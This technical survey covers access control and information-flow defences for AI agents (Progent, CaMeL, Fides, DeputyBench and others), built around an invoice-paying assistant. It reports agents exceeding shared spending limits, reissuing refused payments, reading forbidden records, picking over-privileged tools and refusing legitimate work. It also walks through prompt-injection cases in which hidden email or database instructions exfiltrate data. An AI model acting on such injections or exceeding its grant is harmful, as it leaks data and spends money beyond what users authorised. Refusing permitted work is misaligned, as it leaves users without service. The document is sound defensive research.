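Separate permissions can add up to more than anyone intended. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item, which delegates the purchase to two other agents that may each buy one item. Both obey their limits, but the user ends up with two items.

Looking up the remaining allowance before each purchase is not enough. Both agents may look at the same moment, see that one item remains and buy it. The system has to check the allowance and reserve part of it in a single indivisible step, called an atomic reservation:

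| Event | Bought | Reserved | Still available |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task starts | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent A reserves the item | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent B asks for one and is refused | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent A's order times out, so nobody knows whether it went through | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The shop confirms the order | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The same rule works for money. A payment may proceed only if *spent + reserved + new payment ≤ limit*. Suppose two copies of the invoice assistant share a daily limit of €50,000, of which €43,000 is already spent, and each tries to pay €5,000. Either payment alone would stay within the limit, but both would bring the total to €53,000. With atomic reservations, one payment goes ahead and the other has to wait for the finance manager.

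Ma and colleagues tested a shared limit of this kind. Five customer-service agents could each give a customer up to $20 without approval, while a company handbook set a limit of $40 per customer per quarter. In 47 of 60 runs, payments that were individually permitted added up to more than the shared limit. Agents often exceeded it even when they could see the earlier total. Only one of the 48 runs that broke the limit in any way contained an explicit mention of it.

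After the researchers added a check of the total at the point of payment, none of 20 runs, again with one model, exceeded $40. Some agents still used their own authority to reissue a payment that the finance agent had refused to someone else. A spending limit cannot prevent this when the total stays below the limit.

Retries create a similar problem. If the confirmation is lost, the harness could pay the €8,400 twice. Using the same operation identifier for every attempt lets the service detect the repeat and make only one transfer.

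This works for ordinary software, which repeats exactly the same request. As Zhou and Zhang point out, an agent may instead respond to a timeout by making a new plan. The invoice assistant might split the payment into two transfers of €4,200 or switch to another payment tool. If the new calls carry new identifiers, the service treats them as new payments, and the supplier could receive €16,800.

A company can reduce this risk if the harness takes the identifier from the invoice and the payment service tracks the total for each invoice. The service would then refuse both €4,200 transfers, because the original attempt has already reserved the full amount. But this would not catch a payment made through another system with separate records, or one the assistant had assigned to the wrong invoice.

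### How separate permissions combine

One agent can also influence another's actions without sharing a budget with it. The contract checker cannot pay anyone, but its answer affects whether the orchestrator pays. An attacker who controlled the checker could approve an inflated price and let the orchestrator make the transfer. Someone reviewing only the checker's permissions would see just read access to one contract.

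*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a map of the connections through which agents may influence each other. One agent is connected to another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Messages connect agents in both directions, because an answer can influence the agent that asked for it. The map keeps a connection only if the two agents' permissions reach far enough across the company. An agent's "effective autonomy" then includes the permissions of every agent it can reach along these connections.

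The distance between two resources is *F* × 2^−(2*D*+1), where *D* is the depth of the smallest organisational unit that contains both, counting the whole company as zero, and *F* is a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2. If the contract archive and the payment service both belong to the finance department, *D* is 1 and the distance is between 0.125 and 0.25. If the archive belongs to the legal department instead, the smallest unit containing both is the whole company, so *D* is 0 and the distance is between 0.5 and 1. A company that set its threshold at 0.3 would flag only the connection between departments.

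The example also shows a weakness of the method, because a corrupted answer from the contract checker could cost the company just as much if both systems belonged to finance. Parisel lets each company set the threshold and presents a theory without measurements, so the map is best used to choose which combinations to examine rather than to declare the others safe.

### What revocation cannot undo

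If the clerk withdraws the request to process invoices, the company has to stop the assistant and cancel its authority, which OpenAI treats as separate operations. An emergency shutdown also has to do both, because stopping the task may leave a valid token at another service, and revoking a token doesn't stop work that has already started.

Revocation may also take time to work. A service that checks only a token's signature and expiry will accept a revoked token until it expires, whereas one that checks with the token service each time can refuse it immediately. Kasselman and colleagues recommend short-lived credentials partly because they reduce the need for revocation. With a five-minute token, the delay is at most five minutes, but the assistant could make many payments in that time.

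Authority is harder to withdraw when agents are shared. If two clerks use the same contract checker and one withdraws a task, shutting down the checker would interrupt the other clerk's work. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called VERA that removes individual links in the chain of delegation, so the checker remains available as long as at least one independent chain still authorises its use.

How much revocation can achieve depends on how far the work has gone:

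| State of the work | What revocation does | What else the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant has not yet read a contract | Blocks the read | Nothing |
| The assistant has already copied the contract | Blocks further reads | Control or delete the copy |
| The assistant has submitted a transfer | Blocks new transfers | Ask the payment service to cancel this one |
| A transfer has timed out | Blocks a retry | Find out whether the first attempt succeeded |
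| A supplier has received a competitor's prices | Blocks further messages | Deal with the disclosure, which nobody can reverse |

When a transfer times out, cancelling the grant does not show whether the money has left. Zhou and Zhang recommend recording the request, its unknown outcome and the authority behind it. The €8,400 should therefore stay reserved until the payment service confirms what happened, even though the clerk has withdrawn the task. If the company released it sooner, another agent could spend the same allowance again.

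## Who decides whether a tool call is allowed?

A valid token proves that the invoice assistant may use the payment service on the clerk's behalf, but not that the clerk wanted this particular payment. After the model requests the tool call and before the harness carries it out, something has to decide whether the clerk wanted the payment.

Ordinary software can make most of these decisions because a tool call is structured data. Even if a misleading email led the model to make the call, the harness receives only a function name and a few arguments, which a program called a policy engine can compare with written rules. The policy engine allows the call, blocks it or holds it until a person approves. The same call always gets the same answer under the same rules and facts, regardless of what the email said.

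*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes how Pi, an open-source toolkit for coding agents, can run a developer's check before each tool call. If the check returns "block", Pi drops the call and sends the reason to the model, which can then look for a permitted way to continue.

Many pipelines do not check whether each tool call is allowed. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of agent frameworks, found that the frameworks let developers choose which tools an agent gets but do not authorise individual calls by default. That can leave the model's own judgment as the only safeguard. AWS lists relying on that judgment alone as a common mistake in its guidance on agent security.

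### A rule for the payment tool

The manufacturer could write this rule for the invoice assistant:

```
Before a payment, check:
  Vendor:    has an unpaid invoice on today's approved list
  Amount:    equals that invoice and is at most €10,000
  Account:   is the vendor's account in the vendor database
  Approval:  the day's total stays within €50,000,
             or the finance manager has approved this payment
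If every check passes, allow the payment.
Otherwise, block it and tell the model which check failed.
```

The €8,400 payment to the packaging supplier passes all four checks. If a hidden instruction made the model try to send the money to another account, the payment would fail the account check. Renewing the document-signing subscription would fail the vendor check because no approved invoice covers it.

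Data could still leak through the reference line under this rule. The company could prevent this by requiring the line to contain only the invoice number. The engine also has to take its facts from the company's databases rather than from the model's summary of them, because a misled model could supply false facts along with the false payment.

### Levels of control

A rule about arguments is only one way to limit an agent. A company can restrict privilege at five levels:

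| Level | Limit on the invoice assistant | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | The model has no tool for editing vendor records | It can misuse the tools it does have |
| Calls | It may request a payment only after the contract check | The payment may be for the wrong amount |
| Arguments | The vendor, amount and account must match an approved invoice | An argument that no rule covers can carry data out |
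| Returned data | The vendor database returns account numbers and purchase orders, but no other records | The assistant can misuse the data it receives |
| Delegation | The contract checker may read one contract and cannot pass on wider access | A wrong answer from the checker can still lead to a payment |

Hiding tools is the simplest of these defences, but it is crude. One version has a model choose the necessary tools before a task starts and removes the rest. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) compared it with their own system, which also checks each call's arguments. Choosing whole tools blocked more legitimate work and let more attacks through, because a tool was either missing when the agent needed it or available for any use.

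A model that delegates a subtask also proposes how much authority the sub-agent gets, so something outside the model must limit that authority. In *Authority Is Not a String*, the software sets the maximum authority for the whole task before the agent reads any files or tool results. Sub-agents can receive authority only up to that maximum, which text the agent reads later cannot raise.

### Where the rules come from

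The most direct method is to write the rules by hand. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for this. A rule names an event, the conditions to check and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. In the paper's example, the user has to confirm a money transfer if the recipient is not a verified family member. A finance manager could read such a rule and spot a mistake in it. But people can write rules only for situations they have thought of, and a general-purpose assistant may face thousands of different tasks.

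Progent accepts handwritten rules but can also have a model write them for each task. Suppose the first policy lets the invoice assistant read only the approved list. Once the list arrives, the policy-writing model proposes allowing payments to the packaging supplier. This expands the assistant's permissions, so it needs approval by default. When the assistant finds the invoice, the model proposes allowing only a payment of €8,400, which takes effect automatically because it narrows the permissions.

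A solver, a program that checks logical conditions, determines whether a policy change is a narrowing or an expansion. A change from policy *P* to policy *P*′ is a narrowing if every call allowed under *P*′ was already allowed under *P*. A hostile email may lead the model to propose a new permission, but the solver still classifies the change as an expansion, whatever justification comes with it. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule.

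Conseca, which Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) describe in *Contextual Agent Security*, also has a model write a policy for each task. The model receives the user's request and information the developer trusts, such as a list of email addresses, but never the emails themselves. For a request to answer urgent work emails, the example policy lets Alice send emails to work addresses only if the subject line contains "urgent", and it forbids deleting anything. Each rule comes with an explanation a person can check.

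A rule can also be looser than its explanation. In the example, the condition on recipients searches for "@work.com" anywhere in the address, so it would also accept "eve@work.com.example.net", which is at a different domain. Because the policy-writing model is isolated, it also cannot predict which permissions are needed when the request is to carry out the tasks in a manager's email.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses an agent's plan to work out which permissions the agent needs. It groups tool calls by OAuth scope, the unit in which services such as Gmail grant access to other applications. It treats a scope that covers more tools as broader, and uses an optimisation method to find the least sensitive set of scopes that covers every call in the plan. The user then approves any scope not yet granted. When the researchers asked language models to choose the permissions instead,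 proprietary models found the best set 70% to 83% of the time and open models 20% to 34%.

There may not be a single best set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope does not discuss whether its answer is unique. If one set exposes the mailbox and another exposes the contract archive, neither contains the other, and the choice depends on which exposure the company considers worse. MiniScope also cannot stop misuse within a scope. If the plan includes sending an email, the scope for sending covers every email the agent might write.

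Rules can also come from the user's past preferences. Zhou and Zhang describe one system that predicts which data a person would share in a given context. Another, Janus, applies the user's standing rules first and passes the remaining calls to a permission assistant that can ask the user. Preferences fill in details that a request leaves out, but they are weak grounds for a new commitment. For example, a clerk who has approved 50 payments to the packaging supplier has not approved the next one.

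### What the rules stop, and what they cost

Three of these systems have published results on both harmful actions and legitimate work:

| System and test | Harmful actions | Legitimate work |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, with a simulated household robot | Hazardous tasks completed fell to zero in all ten categories, from as much as 78.57% | Safe tasks completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26% |
| Progent, on AgentDojo | Successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | Roughly unchanged |
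| Conseca, on 20 office tasks | Blocked an inappropriate request to forward security emails | 12 tasks completed on average, against 14 with no policy |

In the Conseca test, a fixed policy that blocked every change to files or mail also stopped the forwarding, but the agent completed none of the 20 tasks. A company that judged policies only by the attacks they stopped would rate this policy and Conseca's equally.

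AgentSpec's result shows that people can write effective rules in its language. It is weaker evidence that people would think of the right rules in advance, because Wang and colleagues wrote their rules from descriptions of the risks they were testing.

Progent's 1.0% attack success rate comes from a setting that automatically approved every expansion of the policy, to imitate a careless user. The result therefore depended on how rarely GPT-4o, which wrote the policies, proposed a harmful permission. An attacker who targeted that model might succeed more often. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. On a second benchmark, 3.9% of attacks succeeded with automatic approval, mostly because the attackers' tools had names and descriptions much like those of legitimate tools.

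### Choosing a plan that fits the grant

MiniScope minimises the permissions for a given plan, but the plan itself may be more intrusive than the task requires. Zhou and Zhang therefore propose a condition on the plan:

*A*(π) ⊆ *G*

Here π is a plan, *A*(π) is the set of permissions it requires, and *G* is the set of permissions in the current grant. The symbol ⊆ means everything in the first set is also in the second.

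Suppose the clerk's grant lets the assistant read the day's invoices and the suppliers' contracts, and pay approved invoices. A plan that compares prices on the company's own server needs only these permissions, so it satisfies the condition. A plan that uses a hosted document service also needs permission to disclose the contract. *G* doesn't include that permission, so the plan fails even though it might produce the same answer.

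The system compares only plans that do the job well enough. Otherwise, the assistant could always reduce its permissions by skipping the contract check. If several of these plans fit within the grant, the system should weigh how much access and disclosure each requires, what it costs and how much work it makes for the user. If none fits, the system can request a specific extension, offer a reduced result or ask the user to clarify the task.

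Agents do not reliably choose the tool with the least privilege on their own. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases. The paper attributes this to pipelines that check privilege only when a call is about to run, so the planner has no information about which of two tools has more privilege.

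Sometimes an agent has to explore before it can tell which plan will work. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising limited exploration first and treating any wider access as a separate request. For example, the invoice assistant could read the contract's table of contents before anyone decides whether it needs the pricing annex.

### When a correct policy becomes a broad permission

A good policy can lose its restrictions on the way to the system that has to apply it. Zhou and Zhang state the condition for avoiding this as:

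α(*E*(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧

In the formula, *P* is the approved policy, and *M*(*P*) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. *E*(*M*(*P*)) is every effect that those controls allow. The function α translates these effects into the policy's terms. For example, a request to a mail server becomes "a summary goes to Alice". ⟦*P*⟧ is the set of effects that the policy permits. The condition holds if the controls allow nothing outside that set.

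The request "send this summary to Alice", which earlier produced a token that was too broad, breaks the condition as follows:

| Part of the formula | In this example |
|---|---|
| *P* | Send this summary to Alice |
| ⟦*P*⟧ | The summary goes to Alice |
| *M*(*P*) | A token with a general permission to send mail |
| α(*E*(*M*(*P*))) | The summary goes to Alice, the summary goes to Bob, a contract goes to Alice, and so on |

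The last row contains effects that ⟦*P*⟧ does not, so the condition fails even though the token is valid. Wei and Xiong (2026) argue in *Access Control for Agentic AI* that restrictions tend to disappear between components this way, so testing each component separately can miss the problem. The company has to pass the recipient and the content restriction on to the mail service, or enforce both before the request reaches it.

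The condition covers only safety. A token that permitted nothing would satisfy it, but Alice would never get her summary. A company therefore also has to test whether its controls allow approved work.

Applying the formula requires knowing what each tool does. Zhou and Zhang propose effect contracts, which explicitly describe the resources a tool may access, the data it may send and to whom, and the changes it may make. The contract for the payment tool would state that it sends the amount and the reference line to the bank, that the supplier can read both, and that money leaves the company's account. A reviewer could then see that data could leave the company through the reference line, which they could not tell from the name "payment tool".

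The policy engine blocks legitimate work if an effect contract lists too much, and lets violations through if the contract omits an effect. The publisher of postmark-mcp, for example, would probably have omitted the hidden copying of customers' emails. Zhou and Zhang suggest checking developers' descriptions against code analysis, trial runs in a closed environment and observed network traffic, and repeating the checks when a tool changes. Wei and Xiong build a complete access-control model on such contracts, but their proof that its checks are sound assumes that the contracts are true. They have not measured the model in a deployed system.

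A correct approval can also become outdated before the tool call runs. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a trading order that waits in a queue after approval. While it waits, new evidence leads the system to reduce the agent's trading limit. The approval carries version number 41 and the current version is now 42, so a check at submission rejects the order until the system authorises it again. Shajari tested this only with a simulated broker. The same check would suit a queued bank transfer, which may wait for hours after the clerk's request.

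### Refusing correctly after reading too much

Checks on payments and emails come too late if the agent has already read information it was not allowed to read. *DeputyBench* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) measured this by testing 11 model configurations on 100 office tasks. Each task had two versions with the same tools and, in all but two tasks, the same request. A record in the company's systems made the request authorised in one version and unauthorised in the other. To pass, an agent had to complete the authorised work and commit no violation in either version, so an agent that refused everything would fail every task.

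In one example, an agent has to pay an invoice to a new recipient. Company policy allows it to open the recipient's confidential bank record only if the recipient has passed verification. A careful agent checks the verification first. If an agent instead requests the policy and the bank record at the same time and then finds that verification has failed, it correctly refuses to pay but has already read a record it was not allowed to open.

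The table shows five of the 11 configurations:

| Model | Passed both versions | Unauthorised version: forbidden reads only | Unauthorised version: forbidden action, such as a payment or disclosure | Authorised version: refused or deferred the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6.2 Astra | 59.8% | 5.7% | 2.0% | 31.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 59.3% | 34.3% | 0.0% | 7.3% |
| GPT 6.2 Sol | 45.1% | 9.3% | 1.2% | 45.2% |
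| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27.3% | 34.0% | 1.5% | 39.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 12.0% | 26.0% | 35.9% | 32.2% |

Gemini 4 Neon read forbidden records in about a third of the unauthorised versions, then refused the forbidden action every time. Gemini 4 Carbon did the same in 34.7%. In the 42 tasks that restricted reading, Neon did this in 81.7% of the unauthorised versions. If Zhao and Lin had ignored these reads, Neon's overall score would have risen from 59.3% to 92.7%. GPT 6.2 Astra's overall score was almost the same as Neon's actual score, but Astra seldom read too early and instead refused nearly a third of the legitimate work.

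Across all models, 78.3% of the violations in unauthorised versions were premature reads, and only 9.3% were wrong decisions by an agent that had already seen the relevant evidence. These shares partly reflect which tasks Zhao and Lin chose to keep based on trial runs on models, so the kinds of failure are more informative than the exact scores.

Four models also attempted a separate set of 24 tasks, fixed before any model ran on them. On the 12 tasks with restricted records, their pass rates ranged from 30.6% to 86.1%. Adding a short checklist of the conditions to confirm, without revealing whether they were met, raised all four pass rates to at least 97.2%. This suggests that the models had failed because they did not anticipate the rules, even though they could apply them. The test was small, and only one model's gain across all 24 tasks remained statistically significant after correction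 for multiple comparisons.

The checklist works only if somebody already knows which conditions apply. A company that knows them can also build them into the database, which would then withhold the bank record until the recipient has passed verification.

### When human approval helps

Some decisions need a person because the pipeline lacks the necessary facts or authority. The finance manager can phone a supplier to confirm a new bank account, or decide whether the company wants to renew a subscription, which no rule about vendors and amounts can determine.

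Zhu and colleagues describe four arrangements in use in 2025. Some products asked the user to approve every tool call, some asked only about risky actions, some asked once when the user connected a service, and some did not ask at all. Asking about every call gives the user the most control in principle, but it causes approval fatigue, in which people stop examining requests and click "yes" out of habit. A clerk who handles 40 invoices a day, with four tool calls for each, would face 160 requests. Answering them at ten seconds each would take almost half an hour, and nearly all would be routine.

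Two published measures indicate how far better rules can reduce the number of requests. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope had a confirmation rate of 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user. In Progent's tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of policy changes were expansions that needed approval. Both figures measure how often the system asks, not how often people approve or how carefully they review each request. Simulated users do not get tired, and whoever reviewed Progent's policies for the test in which no attacks succeeded was probably more attentive than a clerk working through a queue of invoices.

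The content of approval requests matters as much as their number. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, rather than just the name of a familiar service. The harness should take these details from the tool call itself, since a misled model might describe a harmful payment as routine. The approval must also apply to exactly what the reviewer saw. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called SUDP that ties approval to a standardised description of the operation. A separate service holds the credentials and carries out only the matching operation, so approval for an €8,400 payment cannot be used to send €9,400.

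One approval can cover several calls if they belong to the same decision. The finance manager could approve a list of 12 invoices with their amounts, and the assistant could then pay them without asking about each one. Any change to the list would need a new approval. Zhou and Zhang add that a request for wider access should include what that access would permit and whether a less intrusive alternative exists.

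### Automatic reviewers

A second model can review requests much faster than a person. OpenAI calls such reviewers "guardian agents" and says they can evaluate and authorise access, but its guide gives no error rates. OpenAI also warns that an advisory check should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically.

The AgentSpec experiments give a rough idea of the errors to expect. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write rules and tested them on new cases, where the rules caught 87.26% of risky code. For the household robot, the paper's abstract reports a recall of 70.96% and a precision of 95.56%. At those rates, the rules would miss 29 of every 100 hazardous cases, and about four of every 100 interventions would be unnecessary. But the results table lists 95.56% as the share of hazardous cases caught, so the true miss rate is unclear.

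Newer models would probably do better than o1, but a company still has to measure both kinds of error on its own tasks. If the reviewer reads the same email as the agent, an instruction hidden in it may mislead both. A reviewer that sees only the clerk's request, the proposed call and trusted records is harder to deceive, but it may lack the context to judge an unusual case.

### Why limits belong at the affected system

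OpenAI advises placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. The payment service should enforce payment limits, and the code repository should block unsafe changes. A policy engine in the harness can check only the calls that pass through it. For example, one version of Progent sits between an agent and its MCP servers, and Shi and colleagues note that it cannot protect tools built into the agent. An attacker who has taken over the harness can bypass the engine.

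The affected system also has the most current information. The payment service records which invoices it has already paid and how much of the daily limit other agents have reserved. A limit enforced there applies to every agent, including one that another department connected without telling anyone.

The main objection is that the affected system may lack information about the task, as in the subscription renewal. The company therefore has to give the payment service the approved list, either by changing the service or by putting an intermediary in front of it. This takes work, so a company may start with actions that are hard to reverse.

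A check in the harness is useful even then, because it can compare a call with the clerk's request and alert the model early that a plan will fail. For the invoice assistant, the harness and the payment service can both apply the payment rule. If the harness's copy contains a mistake or an attacker disables it, the payment service will still reject an unknown account, a second payment of the same invoice, or an unapproved payment that would take the day's total above €50,000.

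## Can the flow of data itself be controlled?

A rule on a single tool call usually ignores where the data in the call came from. Suppose the invoice assistant may read any supplier's contract to check a price and may also email suppliers to confirm payments. If it reads the contract of the packaging supplier's competitor and then emails those prices to the packaging supplier, both calls pass their checks. The company could block every email after the assistant has read a contract, but that would also stop ordinary payment confirmations that contain nothing from the contract.

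Information-flow control labels data and restricts where the data and anything derived from it can go or what they can influence. Wei and Xiong trace the idea to the 1970s, when the Bell–LaPadula model and Denning's work applied it to secrecy and Biba's work applied it to the trustworthiness of data.

### How labels spread

A confidentiality label records who may read a piece of data. An integrity label records whether the data is trusted or could contain something an outsider wrote. When a program combines two values, the result keeps the restrictions of both. In the scheme that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, only people who may read both inputs may read the result, and the result is trusted only if both inputs are:

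| Data | Trusted | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | Yes | Finance staff, packaging supplier |
| Packaging supplier's email | No | Finance staff, packaging supplier |
| Competitor's contract | Yes | Finance staff, competitor |
| Summary of the email and the contract | No | Finance staff |

Two policies then cover most cases. A consequential action, such as a payment, may run only if no untrusted data influenced it. A message may go out only if every recipient is allowed to read everything in it. The assistant could therefore send the summary to the finance manager but not to the packaging supplier.

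Because anything a language model reads can influence its output, the system has to give the output the labels of everything the model has read. Once the assistant's model reads the supplier's email, all its later tool calls count as untrusted, including the payment the clerk asked for. When Costa and colleagues tested GPT-4o on AgentDojo's banking tasks, an ordinary agent completed 98.8% of them, and the same agent with labels and policies completed 37.5%.

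CaMeL and Fides, two designs from 2025, reduce this loss by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. Both build on a 2023 proposal by Willison to use two models, one that plans and one that reads.

### An invoice in CaMeL

CaMeL adds an interpreter, ordinary software that runs a program line by line. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parts work together. Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to pay the packaging supplier's current order and quote the invoice number. The supplier's email again hides the request to copy competitors' prices into the reference line.

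The planning model receives the clerk's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program:

```
order  = find_order("packaging supplier")
email  = find_email("packaging supplier")
number = ask_reader("What is the invoice number?", email)
pay(order.supplier, order.amount, reference = number)
```

The interpreter then runs it:

1. It fetches the purchase order and the email and attaches the labels from the table above. Neither text goes back to the planning model.
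2. It gives the email to the reading model, which has no tools. The hidden request may mislead this model, but the worst it can do is return a wrong invoice number.
3. It stores the answer with the email's labels, because the answer came from the email.
4. Before the payment, it checks each argument. The policy requires a trusted supplier and amount, and both come from the purchase order. The reference line may contain untrusted text as long as the supplier may read it, which is true here. The payment goes ahead.

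The hidden request fails because no line of the program opens the contract archive, and the email cannot add one. This property, called control-flow integrity, means that untrusted data can affect which planned branch runs but cannot create a new branch.

The labels matter when the program legitimately needs to handle confidential data. Suppose the clerk also wants the price compared with other suppliers' contracts, and the program gives the reading model the email and the contracts together. The model could follow the hidden request and return a competitor's price as the "invoice number". The plan would be unchanged, but the interpreter would refuse the payment because the value carries the contracts' labels, which don't allow the packaging supplier to read it.

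The planning model has to write code for results it will never see, so it needs to know their format in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to give every tool a full description of the data it returns, which they consider a modest, one-time job.

### How Fides differs

Fides, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, plans one action at a time. After each tool call, it gives the planning model the parts of the result that would not make the labels on the model's context more restrictive, and replaces the rest with variable names. The invoice assistant's planner would receive the full purchase order but only a variable name for the body of the email. It could still pass that variable to a tool or have an isolated model extract the invoice number from it.

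Sometimes the planner needs the content to decide what to do next. It can open the variable, but everything it does afterwards carries the variable's labels, so the policy would block a payment. Fides also lets the planner ask the isolated model a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether the email disputes the amount, and see only the "yes" or "no". A single word from a fixed list can hardly carry a hidden instruction, so the company may decide to let the payment depend on it.

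### What the protection costs

Both designs stopped the attacks in AgentDojo, but both completed far fewer ordinary tasks than an undefended agent. The CaMeL figures come from Ma and Schmid (2026), who reran CaMeL for *SecureClaw*, a paper on their own competing system. Their undefended agent used the small model GPT-4o-mini. The Fides figures come from its developers, who used GPT-4o. The Fides completion rates are simple averages over AgentDojo's four groups of tasks.

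| System | Successful attacks, undefended | Successful attacks, defended | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 31.5% | 0 of 629 | 70.1% | 29.9% |
| Fides | 152 | 0 | 84% | 50% |

The two systems' rows are not directly comparable because their models and set-ups differ. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against Fides, but Costa and colleagues reviewed them by hand and rejected them. Without its policies, Fides let 21 attacks through. The ordinary agent with labels and policies also stopped every attack but completed only 42% of tasks, so the policies provided the security, and the hidden variables let Fides complete some of the tasks that the policies would otherwise have blocked. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, Fides's lead over that agent in task completion grew from 8 percentage points to 16.

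CaMeL's policies also reduce task completion. When Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on the banking tasks for *The LLMbda Calculus*, it completed 66.7% of tasks with the policies off and 37.5% with them on.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) contains the only direct comparison of the two designs' token overhead. It adapts both to agents that operate a screen and reports an overhead of 1.88× for CaMeL and 29.6× for Fides. Fides calls its planner again after every action, which probably explains much of the gap. The plans for these screen tasks averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with five for AgentDojo's tasks, so the difference should be smaller for an invoice task.

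Newer models can resist AgentDojo's fixed attacks on their own, and in one 2026 test none succeeded against GPT-5.5 with no defence in place. The advantage of control-flow integrity is that its protection does not depend on how persuasive an injection is.

### Relaxing the rules on purpose

Companies have to act on what outsiders write, so strict labels need exceptions. Zhou and Zhang distinguish two kinds: endorsement, which lets less trusted data influence a protected decision, and declassification, which releases data that the labels would otherwise restrict.

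The "yes" or "no" in Fides is an endorsement, and keeping it that short is only partly reassuring. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a system that asks a source whether a draft is approved for external release, where a one-word answer can send a confidential document out of the company. Somebody therefore has to decide which questions can be answered from a supplier's email. The email could reasonably be used to find which invoice number to quote, but not to establish whether the finance manager has agreed to a higher price.

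Garby and colleagues make these decisions visible in the code. In their agent, Randori, the planning model writes each endorsement into the program before it reads any outside data, so an email cannot add one and a reviewer can find them all. Using Qwen3.7-plus, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks with endorsements and 62.5% without them.

Declassification needs similar judgement. In Ma and Schmid's SecureClaw, the agent receives a reference number instead of the invoice, and a short summary with details such as the vendor, amount and due date. Fixed rules keep at most eight fields, cut text to 512 characters and replace account numbers and email addresses with codes. A confidential discount would fit into 512 characters, so the company still has to choose which fields the agent may see.

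Another approach, robust declassification, permits a release as long as no untrusted data influenced the decision to make it. If the clerk asks the assistant to send a contract to a new outside lawyer, the assistant can send it even though the lawyer is not on the contract's list of readers. An outsider's email cannot trigger such a release. But the model can still pick the wrong lawyer from a trusted address book, and the rule would allow that release.

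### Several agents, browsers and blocked steps

Protecting each agent separately does not protect a pipeline. Peters-Gill and colleagues built one from three CaMeL agents: an orchestrator, a database agent and an agent that sends messages. They asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack and hid an instruction in the database. The orchestrator handled the summary as untrusted data but pasted it into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, and its planner added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

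Multi-CaMeL splits every request between agents into an instruction and data. The instruction goes to the receiving agent's planner, and the interpreter rejects it if it contains anything that came from a tool. The data travels as labelled variables that the planner cannot read. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with five models and 949 attacked runs per model, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. All these runs had the data policies switched off, so they test control-flow integrity but not the protection of secrets.

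On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, individual CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the corresponding losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Some failures were hard to notice. For example, when a sub-agent could not find data for the requested period, it returned data for a nearby one, and the fixed program continued with that data.

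Web pages are harder to label, because a single page can contain a shop's own text, a stranger's review and the user's card details. In *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), website operators label the elements of their pages, and the user lists which operators to trust. The browser agent hides restricted elements in variables, as Fides does. A click on a site where the user may have an account could place an order, so the user has to approve it if untrusted data influenced the agent's decision to click.

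Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on 28 simulated websites against an unusually strong attacker, who could choose the model's output whenever its input contained untrusted text. No attack succeeded, and the agent completed 67.1% to 86.1% of ordinary tasks, depending on the model. The agent needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, and the simulated user always recognised an unsafe request. Real websites would first have to add the labels.

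Before a tool call runs, APPA (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) checks the labels the call would produce. This catches a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call, which a check of the agent's current labels would miss. If APPA blocks a call, it lists what the agent is allowed to do next, such as complete a missing step, remove the sensitive details or get approval for that exact call.

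APPA can also send a temporary copy of the agent to read a risky page. The copy may return only fields in a preset format, such as a ticket number and a severity level, and APPA discards everything else the copy read. APPA cannot undo an email the copy has already sent, and a hostile page can still make the copy return a false severity level.

In 1,320 runs with APPA, no attack succeeded, and the agent completed 64.2% to 91% of tasks, depending on the model and the test. On the office tasks, attacks succeeded against agents with permissive policies in 30% to 39.5% of runs. Much of APPA's task completion depended on its recovery features. With one model, completion of the office tasks fell from 88% to 35% without the suggested ways forward, and to 56.5% without the temporary copies. APPA also did better than Fides in most comparisons, but Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the Fides policies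 themselves, and these lacked several rules that the office tasks tested.

### What the guarantees leave out

All these systems enforce the labels they receive, including wrong ones. If a company marks a shared mailbox as trusted because most of its mail is internal, a hostile email in it reaches the planner as trusted text. SPIDES treats an unlabelled element on a trusted site as trusted and public, so a forgotten label removes the protection. APPA instead marks unlabelled data as unknown and blocks a sensitive action that depends on it unless an approved procedure can supply the label, which is safer but stops more work.

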